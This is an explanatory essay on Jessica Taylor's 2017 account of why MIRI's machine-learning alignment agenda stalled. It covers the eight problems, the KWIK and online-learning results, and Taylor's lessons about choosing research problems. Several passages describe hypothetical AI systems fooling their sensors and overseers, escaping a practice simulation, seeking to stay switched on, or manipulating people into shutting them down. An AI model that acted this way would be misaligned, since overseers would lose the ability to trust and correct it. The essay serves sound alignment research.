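# Jessica Taylor's 2017 explanation for no longer working on MIRI's machine learning alignment agenda

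## What the agenda asked for and why MIRI started it

"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS) is a list of eight research problems that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published in 2016. The problems are in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their operators intend, and concern systems far more capable than any that existed at the time. Jessica Taylor led the writing of the list and was the project's official lead. A year later, in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, Taylor (2017) reported that the work had gone slowly, explained why, and described how the experience had changed Taylor's thinking about choosing research problems.

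Taylor begins the essay by saying that it is a personal statement, not an official MIRI one, and that it does not represent the others who worked on the agenda. The archive of GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong, dates the essay to 1 June 2017. It first appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI had opened in March 2015 for technical discussion of its research problems (MIRI, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Bensinger (2017) listed it among that forum's new posts in *June 2017 Newsletter* on 16 June.

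### A second agenda at MIRI

AAMLS inherited MIRI's way of working, which Taylor contrasted with ordinary AI research in a public question session in October 2016 (MIRI, 2016). She said that most AI researchers ask how to build a practical system that achieves some outcome, while MIRI asks how one would achieve it in principle, given, for example, unlimited computing power or extremely powerful machine learning.

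Since late 2014, most of this work had followed what MIRI later named the agent foundations agenda, a mathematical programme on how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, make decisions and trust itself. Its topics include decision theory, logical uncertainty (what probability to give a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted) and Vingean reflection (how a reasoner can draw reliable conclusions about a reasoner smarter than itself). The agenda does not depend on when advanced AI arrives or on what techniques produce it.

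Around March 2016, Taylor came to think that safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning systems specifically. At about the same time, some other researchers shortened their "timelines", their estimates of how long it would take to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities at or above human level. Taylor discussed this with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, its executive director Nate Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and others, and ended up with a list of problems that seemed useful to think about.

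MIRI announced the programme on 4 May 2016 in a post by Taylor. Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, then half of the research team, were to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. In July, Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues released the paper, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It credits Christiano with seeding many of the initial ideas, though he was not an author.

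Soares described the staffing again in MIRI's strategy update that August. About half of the institute's research effort would go to the new agenda, with Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey joining the original three. In the same update, Soares graded MIRI's progress during 2015. The good marks went to topics from the older programme, such as logical uncertainty. He reported only limited progress on value specification (stating the right goal) and error tolerance (staying safe when the goal is slightly wrong), the two areas on which AAMLS would concentrate. Value specification had been a low priority in 2015, so its poor mark partly reflects low effort, but progress on error tolerance fell short of what Soares had expected. For 2016 he forecast modest progress in both, and thought it hard to say whether such a new programme would produce any big breakthrough.

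In the October session, Taylor gave several reasons for taking on the agenda. If AGI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on its safety, so an extra researcher who plans for that case does more good. Machine learning systems are concrete and therefore easy to think about. Good early papers might "seed" the field for others. Soares shared this hope, since MIRI wanted more machine learning researchers to take up alignment. Taylor also said it would be quite difficult to think about alignment at all without thinking about how to train a learning system with feedback.

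### The assumptions and the standard of success

MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a talk Taylor gave in 2016, lists three assumptions behind the agenda: that future AI would probably look like a more powerful version of present machine learning, that AGI would probably arrive within a couple of decades, and that it was both wise and feasible to study "task-directed" AI. A task-directed system carries out a fairly concrete job, such as curing cancer or building a million houses, with some human help in clarifying the job and checking the plans. Taylor was not confident that all three assumptions were true, but thought they were plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

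Task-directed AI was more modest than a system designed to learn human values and then do whatever people would approve of on reflection, which would not count as task-directed. Taylor hoped task-directed systems would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe, after which people could work on more ambitious designs under less time pressure.

Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They granted that this may seem extreme in machine learning, where a low error rate is usually good enough, but they argued that a low rate is not enough when one small mistake can be catastrophic. They rejected conformal prediction, an existing technique, partly because it produces a set of possible answers that contains the true one only about 95% of the time, when even a single error could be highly undesirable.

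The agenda also required solutions to keep working as systems became more capable. A safety measure that depends on the machine never discovering some fact or thinking of some strategy was therefore not satisfactory in the long run. Neither was a method that works in theory but takes too many resources to use. Together, these conditions rule out most of the approaches an engineer would try first.

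### The eight problems

When the paper came out, MIRI's blog post *New paper* (27 July 2016) divided the problems by how much freedom they leave the machine. Inductive ambiguity identification, robust human imitation and informed oversight all rely on human involvement for safety. The other five concern systems that act on their own where nobody can supervise them.

*Inductive ambiguity identification* means getting a learning system to notice when its training data do not settle how to treat a new case, and to ask. Taylor and her colleagues illustrate it with an old parable in which the US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well, but only because all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunny weather and all the American ones in cloudy weather, so it has learned to measure brightness. A better system would notice that it had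 never seen a Soviet tank under cloud and ask its user how to classify one. The tank story may not be true, but the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them about a similar case in his own laboratory. A classifier there sorted microscope slides of bugs with remarkable accuracy by using the size of the air bubbles, which varied with the day each slide was made.

In *robust human imitation*, the machine's entire objective is to do what a trusted human would do if given time to think. Suppose one system tries to answer questions as a particular person would, while a second tries to tell its answers from the person's. If the second system understands grammar but not content, the first will learn to write grammatical answers, but training won't push it to write correct ones. The authors also wondered whether imitation would work for difficult tasks. To copy an engineer designing a new type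 of jet engine, a machine might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

*Informed oversight* starts from the fact that some bad actions are easier to commit than to detect. A system trained to write novels might plagiarise one and disguise the copying with a simple rewriting scheme. A human judge could easily miss this, even if the judge is much more intelligent than the system. Christiano suggested training the system to produce a report along with each action, such as a list of the books a story borrows from. Designers can ask for that list because they have already thought of plagiarism, but nobody knew what form a report should take to also expose tricks the designers had not thought of.

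MIRI thought that asking about ambiguous cases was probably too mild a restriction by itself, and that strict imitation of a human was probably too inefficient to build. Informed oversight was the compromise between them. But where no human can watch the system, safety has to come from its goal and from how it pursues that goal.

*Generalizable environmental goals* are goals about the state of the world rather than about what a system's sensors report. If the goal is to get a sandwich into a room, fooling the camera into registering a sandwich should not count. But the designers may have only the camera, a scale and a human pressing a button to train the system with, and a clever enough system could fool all of them at once.

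*Conservative concepts* concerns another way a system can satisfy the letter of a request. A system shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then told to make screwdrivers, may make extremely tiny ones because they are cheaper. The concept it learns should be narrow enough to exclude such oddities but broad enough to include more than the original 10,000 screwdrivers. MIRI illustrates the difference from ambiguity identification with a cooking robot that has an understocked fridge and could cook the cat. An ambiguity-identifying robot would stop and ask whether cats are food, while a conservative one would assume they are not.

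*Impact measures* would penalise side effects, such as a system stripping the neighbours' houses for materials to build a house for a homeless family. One existing proposal defined impact as the difference between the world if the system acted and the world if it did nothing. The family moving in would also count as impact, so the system could lower its measured impact by building the house and then keeping the family out.

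The aim of *mild optimization* is a system that does not try too hard to achieve its goal. A machine told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips might use every resource within reach to make sure it has made 1,000. Telling it to stop at a 99.9% chance of success does not obviously help, because the first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and that plan may pass the threshold too. In 2015 Taylor had proposed quantilization, in which the system picks at random from, say, the top 1% of its possible actions. This requires a starting distribution of actions that is safe to sample from and whose best 1% will still get the job done, and such a distribution is difficult to define.

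*Averting instrumental incentives* concerns subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on or acquiring money and computing power. The obvious fixes tend to backfire. For example, a system rewarded for shutting down whenever humans want it to has an incentive to make them want to shut it down.

The categories overlap. For example, an agent with no incentive to gather resources would be easier to keep mild, and a conservative concept could be the set of cases that an ambiguity identifier classifies as clear. MIRI saw this as a strength. Ideas from one problem might carry over to another, and if some of the eight problems turned out to be unsolvable, solutions to the rest would still be useful.

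### Between two other agendas

A month before the AAMLS paper, a group from Google Brain, OpenAI and academia, led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, released its own list, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In a newsletter, MIRI (2016) welcomed it as a very promising research agenda. Christiano was a co-author, and the two lists overlap a good deal. The table follows MIRI's chart relating all three agendas; some of the correspondences are rough.

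| AAMLS agenda | Agent foundations agenda | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Ambiguity identification | Robustness to distributional change |
| Informed oversight | – | Scalable oversight |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Realistic world-models | Avoiding reward hacking |
| Impact measures | Domesticity | Avoiding negative side effects |

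The row on oversight shows how the two agendas differ in outlook. Amodei's group worried that human feedback is expensive, which is already a problem for anyone training a system, and wanted to make better use of a small amount of it. Taylor and colleagues worried that the system might be deceiving the person who gives the feedback, even if the feedback is cheap.

MIRI described the agent foundations agenda as starting with the long-term problems that people understand least, because those are most likely to change the overall picture. It described "Concrete Problems" as starting with the long-term problems that apply best to current systems, because those connect most easily to existing research. AAMLS fell between the two, since its view of AI came from machine learning, as that of Amodei's group did, but it still involved reasoning about machines that nobody could yet build or test, as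 MIRI's work usually did.

Four of its eight problems have no counterpart in the "Concrete Problems" column: human imitation, conservative concepts, mild optimization and averting instrumental incentives. Taylor and colleagues said they had spent less time on places where they could build on existing research programmes and more on surveying entirely new directions. They knew of nobody who had tried to penalise a system for optimizing too hard, and it was not yet clear how to measure optimization. They were also unsure whether the phrase "conservative concepts" described a real category.

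## Where the technical work got stuck

A year later, Taylor could point to results on only one of the eight problems, inductive ambiguity identification. In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, she linked four forum posts from her work on it with Ryan Carey and said this line of thinking now seemed like a dead end, though she was not very confident of that. She and her colleagues understood many of the other problems slightly better than before, but their understanding was still vague and had not brought them closer to solutions.

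In the work on ambiguity, researchers could state and prove a theorem, but it held only under assumptions that a powerful system in the real world would not meet. The work on environmental goals got stuck at an earlier stage, because nobody could say what the theorem should be.

### A learner that knows what it knows

The natural starting point for ambiguity identification was KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning, in which a system answers only when all its remaining hypotheses agree and otherwise asks a human. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced it for settings where a learner's actions affect which examples it sees next. This suited the agenda because many guarantees in machine learning assume that future examples will resemble the training examples. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that this assumption fails if, say, the Soviets learn that a tank classifier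 is in use and start disguising their tanks.

Suppose a learner starts with 100 hypotheses about which pictures show Soviet tanks. Each hypothesis gives a definite yes or no for every picture, and one of the 100 is right. When a new picture arrives and all the remaining hypotheses agree, the learner gives their answer. Otherwise, it asks a human and throws out every hypothesis that got the picture wrong.

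This learner never makes a mistake, because the right hypothesis always remains, so any answer shared by all the remaining hypotheses must be correct. It asks at most 99 questions, because each question removes at least one hypothesis and never the right one.

A KWIK learner with 100 hypotheses may need to ask 99 questions. Suppose one hypothesis is that no picture shows a Soviet tank, and each of the others is that exactly one particular picture does. If there are in fact no Soviet tanks, each of those 99 pictures triggers a question and removes only one hypothesis. Seven questions would be enough if each one halved the set, but a KWIK learner can't choose which pictures it sees. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives the same count for a learner that goes with the majority of its hypotheses instead of asking. With N hypotheses, that learner can make up to N − 1 mistakes,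 where a KWIK learner would ask up to N − 1 questions.

All of this depends on the right hypothesis being in the set. If all 100 hypotheses are about brightness or background, they can all classify a picture the same wrong way, and the learner will answer without asking anyone, as in the tank story. Taylor and colleagues wanted a learner that would detect when the world contained patterns that none of its hypotheses could capture. A variant called agnostic KWIK learning handles some of these cases, but the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even when the hypotheses are simple linear rules.

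The other obstacle was the size of the set of possible rules. Efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets, such as a small finite list or linear rules with few variables. A family of rules defined by just 50 yes-or-no settings has about a quadrillion members, and a guarantee that the learner will ask fewer than a quadrillion questions is too weak to help the person answering them. Taylor and colleagues suggested extending KWIK to neural networks, but thought this would very likely require different statistical assumptions.

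It was also unclear whether KWIK captured the original problem. *Inductive ambiguity*, an article on LessWrong, points out that a person shown the tank pictures might ask whether the user meant to distinguish tanks or weather, and explain the difference in words. It adds that noticing such an ambiguity is not obviously the same task as learning a boundary from as few labelled examples as possible.

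### What Taylor and Carey tried

MIRI hired Carey in September 2016 to support Taylor's work on the agenda (MIRI, 2017). Carey wrote up several of Taylor's ideas as posts about online learning, where a system has to make decisions while it is still learning.

*Online Learning 1*, on "bias-detecting" learners, took its main idea from logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for dealing with logical uncertainty. The learner has a panel of experts, each of which is a rule for revising the learner's prediction rather than a source of its own predictions. The learner searches for a prediction that the experts' combined revisions, weighted by how much it relies on each expert, would leave unchanged.

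For example, suppose one expert always moves a probability halfway towards 1 and another always halves it. If the learner gives the first expert 80% of the weight, it predicts 0.8, because the first expert would raise this to 0.9, the second would cut it to 0.4, and the weighted average of the two is 0.8 again. The learner then adjusts the weights according to how well each revision would have done. Over time it does nearly as well as if it had taken the best expert's advice at every step, so no expert on the panel can keep correcting a bias that the learner fails to correct itself.

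In the comments, one reader noted that finding the balanced prediction is computationally hard in general. Another found that Blum and Mansour had published a very similar idea in 2007, for a simpler kind of revision where the balanced prediction is easy to find. The guarantee also covers only total performance over many rounds, so a learner could satisfy it and still make one disastrous mistake, which would violate the agenda's standard of zero significant mistakes.

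*Online Learning 2* addresses catastrophes directly. It gives the learner a practice phase in which catastrophic choices do no harm, because they are either simulated or only evaluated by humans. The learner must then settle on one strategy and use it for real. If catastrophes are rare, ordinary trial and error needs an enormous number of practice rounds to find them. Taylor proposed giving the learner a rough guess about where catastrophes occur, letting it practise mostly there, and capping the penalty for each one.

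The new method can need far fewer rounds. If rewards go up to 1, a catastrophe counts as a loss of a million, and the guess never understates the danger of a situation by more than a factor of ten, the number of rounds needed is proportional to about a trillion for the standard method and about 150 for the new one. But the new method requires that the situations the learner will face later are known in advance, that some strategy never causes a catastrophe, and that the guess is roughly right for every strategy in every situation. Carey called these requirements "very tricky to meet". He also noted that the method fails if the system can escape from the simulation, because its practice mistakes would then have real effects.

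In *Online Learning 3*, an adversary chooses the situations, and the learner decides when to practise and when to act for real. Over T steps, both its shortfall against the best strategy and the number of practice steps grow in proportion to T to the power 5/6, however severe the catastrophes are. Both therefore shrink relative to T, but slowly. Leaving constants aside, a million steps would include 100,000 practice steps, and cutting that share from 10% to 1% would take a trillion steps. Carey described the result as a proof of concept and thought he could improve the rate. The learner still needed an option that was always safe, which a self-driving car may not have because it can't stop wherever it is. It also needed estimates of how often to check for danger, and these could never be too low or, overall, much too high.

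Taylor did not explain why this now looked like a dead end. The most likely reason is that the hard part is in the proofs' assumptions. They start with a system that already has a decent guess about where the catastrophes are, which is much of what ambiguity identification was supposed to provide.

### Did it turn out to be a dead end?

Theorists have since taken the idea of asking for help much further. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda gave the first formal results for a system that learns to imitate someone in an environment that never resets, so it cannot undo a mistake by starting over. They bounded its errors after a finite time, whereas earlier results for such general environments only described behaviour in the limit.

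*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) came closest to what Taylor and Carey wanted. Its agent can ask a mentor what to do, and it aims to avoid catastrophe throughout the run while asking less and less often.

They began by proving that this is impossible in general. Suppose the possible situations are points on a line divided into many short sections, each with its own right action, so that asking about one section teaches the agent nothing about the others. An agent that seldom asks must guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over a long enough run the risks add up to near-certain disaster, even though the mentor could have avoided it.

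The task becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that ordinary methods can learn. Plaut and colleagues also assume, as they do in the impossibility proof, that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as good in a very similar one. The agent usually takes the action it guesses the mentor would take, but asks for help when the situation is too different from any in which the mentor has shown it that action. Unlike a KWIK learner, it can make mistakes, but only minor ones, and allowing them lets it handle infinitely many hypotheses. As the run gets longer, the risk it adds to the mentor's own and the share of steps on which it asks both shrink towards zero.

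In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended this to agents that must also earn a high reward in a world where some actions are irreversible. They do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. When it takes many variables to describe a situation, the number of questions the agent asks grows almost as fast as the number of steps. Leaving constants aside, their formula gives about 530,000 questions in a million steps for ten variables, and about 930,000 for a hundred. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they call a major open problem.

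Others have relaxed the ban on mistakes. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes a middle ground between KWIK, which allows no mistakes, and ordinary online learning, where the learner can't answer "don't know". *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) bounds the number of mistakes for a learner that can decline to answer. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), the learner can give several possible labels at once, but the theory still assumes the hypothesis set contains a correct hypothesis.

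Taylor was wrong if by "dead end" she meant that nothing more could be proved about machines that ask for help, but I don't think she meant anything that broad.

Her remark was about one line of work, and later results in that line mostly support it. The theorems still require a known class of policies and a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar situations. Recognising those situations is most of what ambiguity identification was meant to do.

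### The sandwich in the room

Taylor and colleagues used their sandwich example to sketch a possible solution for environmental goals. The system has learned a detailed model of the world, and the designers need a utility function that scores each possible state of that world, high if there is a sandwich in the room and low if there isn't.

They start from one state, G, in which there is certainly a sandwich, because a human put it there while the system watched. The system's goal is to bring about a state similar to G. To define "similar", they use a feature map φ, which boils each detailed state down to a short list of numbers. The utility of a state S is then

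U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

or minus the distance between the features of S and the features of G. The best possible score is zero, for a state whose features match G exactly. Everything now depends on φ.

In state A, the system has put a real sandwich in the room. In state B, it has held a printed photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera, put a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricked the human into pressing the button that signals success. The sensors give the same readings in both states, so φ has to distinguish them in some other way. Taylor and colleagues proposed choosing features that help predict future observations. If the system moves the camera, it will still show a sandwich in A but will reveal a sheet of paper in B. Features that predict this difference will have different values in A and B, so A can score higher.

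In state C, the system has unplugged its sensors and connected itself to a simulated world. It has programmed the simulation to show exactly what it would see after A, whatever it does next. The predicted observations are the same for C and A, so the simulated sandwich scores as well as the real one.

The proposed fix was to look at how the system got there. Just before entering the simulation, the system could still back out and see that there is no sandwich, so the features of that earlier moment should be far from A's. If φ can only change slowly, the features just after entering the simulation must also be far from A's. For example, if the earlier moment is 10 units from A and the features can move at most 1 unit per step, the first simulated state is at least 9 units from A.

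However, the limit applies to each step separately. After ten steps in the simulation, the features could have drifted all the way to A's, and the argument no longer rules anything out. The designers also cannot freeze the features, because they have to change when someone actually brings in a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues thought the approach was worth exploring but said it needed more work to formalize and test.

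Taylor's main complaint would still apply to a precise version. A mathematician could prove that slow features separate A from C in some particular model. But the goal is to prove that the system gives a high score only to states where there is really a sandwich in the room, and nobody had a general way to express "really a sandwich in the room" mathematically without referring to the sensors or to whatever the system had learned. Earlier proposals had the same problem because they required the designer to specify what a state of the world is, which goals are plausible in advance, and how goals relate to observations. Taylor and colleagues credited Everitt and Hutter with removing the last requirement in some cases, but the other two remained.

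This is why Taylor wrote that it was not clear that the problem had a recognizable mathematical statement. KWIK learning, by contrast, has a guarantee that the learner makes no mistakes and asks at most N − 1 questions. A researcher can write down that guarantee before knowing how to achieve it, then check whether a proposed method meets it.

A similar puzzle came up later under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". An AI predicts what a camera pointed at a diamond will show, and the task is to train a "reporter" that tells people whether the diamond is really there, not just whether it will appear to be. One option is to favour simple reporters. A comment on the LessWrong post *Implications of automated ontology identification* objects that this could exclude the honest reporter, which might have to be complicated because it translates from a very large and sophisticated AI. Favouring slow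 features has the same weakness, because slowness is a general property and the slow features may not be the ones that track sandwiches.

### Other reasons for the slow progress

Taylor thought progress was slow mainly because the problems were very hard. She described the agenda as "going for the throat" because it assumed powerful learning systems and aimed to solve the whole alignment problem, including how to specify the goal. The agent foundations agenda did this to a lesser extent, so its researchers could make progress on a topic such as logical uncertainty without first having to define a concept such as "sandwich".

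Another reason was Taylor's strong preference for theory over experiment, which she called a personal bias and was not sure the field as a whole should share. The AAMLS problems turned out not to suit pure theory, and the 2016 paper had suggested some experiments. For conservative concepts, it proposed applying existing techniques for simplifying data and detecting anomalies, then looking for where the resulting system broke down. Part of the difficulty may have been that the problems did not suit the person leading the work, and a more experimental team might have got further on some of them.

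Finally, Taylor spent much of the year on other things, because she kept finding work that felt better to think about. She listed logical induction around September 2016, the disagreements between Christiano and Yudkowsky in November and December, benign induction (making predictions from many hypotheses without letting a hostile one steer the result) in January and February, and social epistemology and strategy from February to April. The essay dates the January to April work to 2016, but she almost certainly meant 2017, because the list is in date order and the agenda did not exist in January 2016.

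On that reading, the other projects took up at least part of seven of the roughly ten months between the paper and the essay. Taylor admitted that she had mostly done other things while officially leading the project, which made the official story "somewhat misleading". She still thought this was mostly the right choice, because she expected the other work to be more valuable.

Taylor suspected that her drift away from the agenda had to do with how hard the problems were. That is possible, since researchers do tend to leave problems they can't find a way to work on. But logical induction was MIRI's biggest result in years and would have drawn her away from a tractable problem too. Little progress after little work is weak evidence that a problem is intractable. In its review of 2016, MIRI also gave more ordinary explanations. The research was still at a very early stage, and the team had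 spent much of the second half of the year writing up results and proposals, which Soares counted among his main mistakes of 2016. MIRI wrote that the tractability of the AAMLS problems "remains to be seen".

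## What Taylor concluded about choosing research problems

Taylor had largely made up her mind about the AAMLS agenda while MIRI was still waiting to see how tractable its problems were. In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, she describes four changes in her thinking that made the agenda seem worse to her than it had a year earlier. Only some of these changes came from working on the agenda.

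### Plausible problems and strong intuitions

Taylor had put most of the eight problems on the list because they seemed important and it seemed plausible that someone could solve them. Solving them usually seemed plausible because an existing method had a known flaw and there was a vague sense that one could do better, for example because humans do something different. With environmental goals, the flawed method was to train the system on a reward signal, which it can learn to fake. The sense that one could do better might come from the fact that a hungry person wants a sandwich and won't settle for a photograph of one. This suggests that a solution exists, but it gives a researcher little to start from, because nobody knows how people do it either.

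Taylor now thought it better to choose problems that one strongly suspects can be solved. Her examples came from the agent foundations agenda. The most important was logical uncertainty, which logical induction had largely solved in 2016, at least for a reasoner with unlimited time.

Logical induction works like a stock market for mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true, so its price can serve as a probability. The traders are all the betting strategies a computer can run reasonably quickly. A set of prices over time is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

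Suppose each statement is that a particular digit of π, too far out for anyone to have calculated, is a 7. If the market kept pricing these statements at 15 cents, a trader could profit by repeatedly selling them, because only about one in ten would pay out. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents. If a trader detects that every statement of some other kind turns out to be true, it can buy new ones early and push their price towards a dollar long before anyone proves them. The algorithm that sets the prices searches for values at which the traders' combined strategy can't gain anything. Taylor and Carey borrowed this idea for their bias-detecting learner.

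The method is far too slow to use, and its guarantees mostly describe what happens eventually. Such loose requirements are also why researchers could expect a solution before they had one. A machine with unlimited time can go through every possible proof, so it will eventually settle any statement that has a proof or a refutation. It was also reasonable to hope for a mathematical counterpart to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method from the 1960s that predicts a stream of data by weighing every computer program that could have produced it. In the long run, it predicts very well. By late 2015, according to MIRI's review of 2016, work led by its researcher Scott Garrabrant had divided logical uncertainty into two subproblems. Garrabrant then found one algorithm that solved both.

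Taylor admitted that strong intuitions can be wrong, but argued that they still come from a strong model, which a researcher can test by doing the work they suggest. For example, in the 1920s David Hilbert was confident that mathematicians could find a complete set of axioms for mathematics and prove them consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that they couldn't, and logicians learned a great deal from the failure because Hilbert had been so definite about what he expected. A plausibility argument is harder to learn from. If the slow-features idea for environmental goals fails, it is still just as plausible that people manage to have such goals somehow.

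Taylor's evidence for the rule is fairly thin. She compares problems that MIRI had worked on for years with problems that a few people had worked on part-time for about a year, and she already knew which had gone well. MIRI's expectations for 2016 were wrong in both directions. It had seen no major advance in Vingean reflection since late 2012, so it planned to give the topic less attention and predicted limited progress. Logical induction then solved several of the open problems there, and MIRI graded the year's progress as modest to strong. MIRI made less progress on error tolerance than it had forecast. Taylor could reply that these were forecasts for a single year, and that one could be sure some kind of self-trust was possible without knowing when anyone would find it. That is fair, but an intuition that doesn't indicate when a solution will be found is less useful for deciding what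 to work on now.

If everyone followed the rule, nobody would work on environmental goals, which Taylor counts among the essential problems. The best answer to this objection is the example of Vingean reflection, where researchers were stuck for years until someone solved a related problem. But working on related problems first takes time and may not help. MIRI's senior staff had also come to expect AGI sooner than before, as they explained in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). The rule makes most sense for one researcher deciding how to spend the next year, while a whole field should probably keep a few people on the problems that nobody has a good feeling about.

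### Problems that are philosophically hard

Taylor had also come to believe that some essential problems in AI safety are philosophically hard as well as mathematically hard. She used "philosophically hard" to mean that researchers will fail if they try to make their present ideas precise, because those ideas are confused. Her examples were benign induction, environmental goals and bounded logical uncertainty, which is the problem of what a reasoner should believe about mathematics when its computing time is limited.

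One example is benign induction, which aims to stop a hostile hypothesis from steering the predictions. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor imagines people who want to know what someone would say after thinking for a year in a sealed room. They use an inductor, a machine that predicts the next bits of a sequence. They give it the data so far from some sensor and ask it to predict what the person will produce. If the prediction is good, they get the results of the year's thinking right away. This task is close to robust human imitation, which is on the AAMLS list.

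Suppose the machine uses Solomonoff induction, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. One program describes our universe and specifies where in it the sensor is. A second describes a different universe, where intelligent beings evolve and choose the program's output. Christiano had pointed out that such beings could work out that somebody is using this kind of inductor. They would then only have to specify our sensor among the places where people use inductors, while the first program has to specify it among all places in our universe. If this takes 150 bits for the beings and 200 for the first program, and the two programs are otherwise equally long, the second gets about a quadrillion times as much weight. The beings can predict correctly until people are about to make an important decision, and then predict whatever gives the beings influence over it.

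Taylor calls the beings' advantage an "anthropic update", meaning that they draw conclusions from the fact that someone is consulting an inductor at all. Solomonoff induction can't do this by itself. One could try to invent a "naturalized" inductor that can, because it represents itself as a physical object and estimates where in the universe it might be.

But then aliens in our own universe could build many such inductors, give them the data they guess ours has seen, and follow it with a message designed to manipulate us. If they built 999 for every natural one, an inductor with our data would probably be one of theirs. Ours would therefore be correct to give their message a probability of about 99.9%, and the people using it would read the message as a prediction.

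Even if the inductor learned to ignore simulations because they are not real, Taylor argues, the aliens could use real planets instead. They could fill some galaxies with "zoo" Earths and use tiny robots to influence what the person in the sealed room says on each one. The aliens' message would then be the correct prediction on most physical Earths.

Taylor next considers giving more weight to inductors whose users have more influence over the universe, since a natural Earth should have more influence than a zoo. This requires the designers to know which parts of the universe are important before they have a machine they can use to learn anything about it. If they get it wrong, the aliens can give their zoos control of a worthless region that the designers overrated. Taylor and Christiano were both pessimistic about this approach.

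Another option is to penalise hypotheses that need a lot of computation, since predicting one person in a room shouldn't require simulating a galaxy full of aliens. Taylor doubted this would be enough, because a hypothesis could use abstract reasoning to estimate how likely it is that Earth is a zoo, without simulating the zoo. One reader didn't see how this could work, since the hypothesis would still have to determine what the aliens wanted it to predict.

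Another reader argued that the inductor isn't making a mistake, because if you had good reason to think that aliens had made many copies of you, you would be right to take seriously the possibility that you are a copy. If only the original's choices matter much, you should still act as though you were the original, and a machine with the right goals would do this without being told which places are important. But the machine would probably have to learn those goals by watching people, and the aliens could corrupt its predictions about people too. The reader suggested that the machine rely only on predictions where the honest and hostile hypotheses agree, which a reply compared to KWIK learning. This approach would bring back KWIK's main requirement, that the right hypothesis is in the set, and would also require that hypothesis to have a reasonable share of the weight.

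Nobody will ever run Solomonoff induction, because it would need unlimited computing power, but Taylor thought the problem could also arise in a large enough convolutional neural network, which applies the same small rule at every position in its input. Such a network can run the Game of Life, a simple grid world that can in principle carry out any computation, including one that contains intelligent beings. Christiano thought that networks that don't reuse rules in this way were probably safe, because each step of the computation would have to be set separately. Taylor doesn't estimate how large a network would have to be, so it is hard to know how far the argument applies to systems that people will actually build.

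Taylor based her view that these problems are philosophically hard on her own attempts to think about them. After a long time, she tried to picture a satisfying solution concretely, with a particular method and a proof that gives high confidence that the method will work. She found it hard to imagine the proof's premises or conclusion. She concluded that researchers will need to make large changes to their basic concepts before they can even choose the right problems to formalize.

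Mathematicians often can't imagine a proof until they find it, so failing to imagine one is usually weak evidence that none exists. But Taylor had trouble imagining the theorem itself, and benign induction shows why. The premises would have to say which Earths count and which parts of the universe matter, and a mathematician can't settle those questions by calculating. However, people had also wondered what it could mean for the probability of a mathematical statement to be reasonable, and the market definition answered much of that question. A good definition can therefore resolve a problem even when it is philosophically hard. Taylor's view allows for this, but it implies that nobody can plan the work the way they can plan a proof.

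The distinction matters more in 2026, because AI can now solve many open problems that mathematicians have stated precisely. If benign induction were only mathematically hard, researchers could give it to an AI, but someone first has to work out how to state the problem precisely.

AI may help with that as well, but people will find it harder to tell whether the help is good. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts experimental alignment work, which people can check much as they check other science, with conceptual work, which they check mainly by thinking about it. A commenter on the essay adds that training an AI on the results of experiments and proofs may not make it good at conceptual work, except by luck.

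### Why no agenda was enough

Taylor knew of four agendas for AI alignment: AAMLS, agent foundations, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and Christiano's research programme. She thought that each offered a useful perspective but was quite limited, because it contained "impossible" problems, ignored large parts of AI safety, or both. She expected any solution to the whole problem to come from perspectives that did not yet exist, so she had moved to a less rigid way of working.

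She doesn't say which agendas have which fault, but AAMLS mostly contains "impossible" problems, while "Concrete Problems" probably leaves more out.

Any list would probably have at least one of these faults. If some part of alignment is beyond anyone's current understanding, a list either includes that part and contains an "impossible" problem, or omits it and is incomplete. Taylor's complaint is less damaging to the four agendas than it sounds, because it follows almost directly from her belief that some essential problems are philosophically hard. Her practical conclusion still holds, since finishing everything on any one list would not be enough.

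In early 2017, for example, Taylor, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat were looking for methods of induction that don't give rise to misaligned agents. MIRI noted that this work didn't fit particularly well under any heading of the agent foundations agenda, so a researcher who kept to those headings might not have worked on it.

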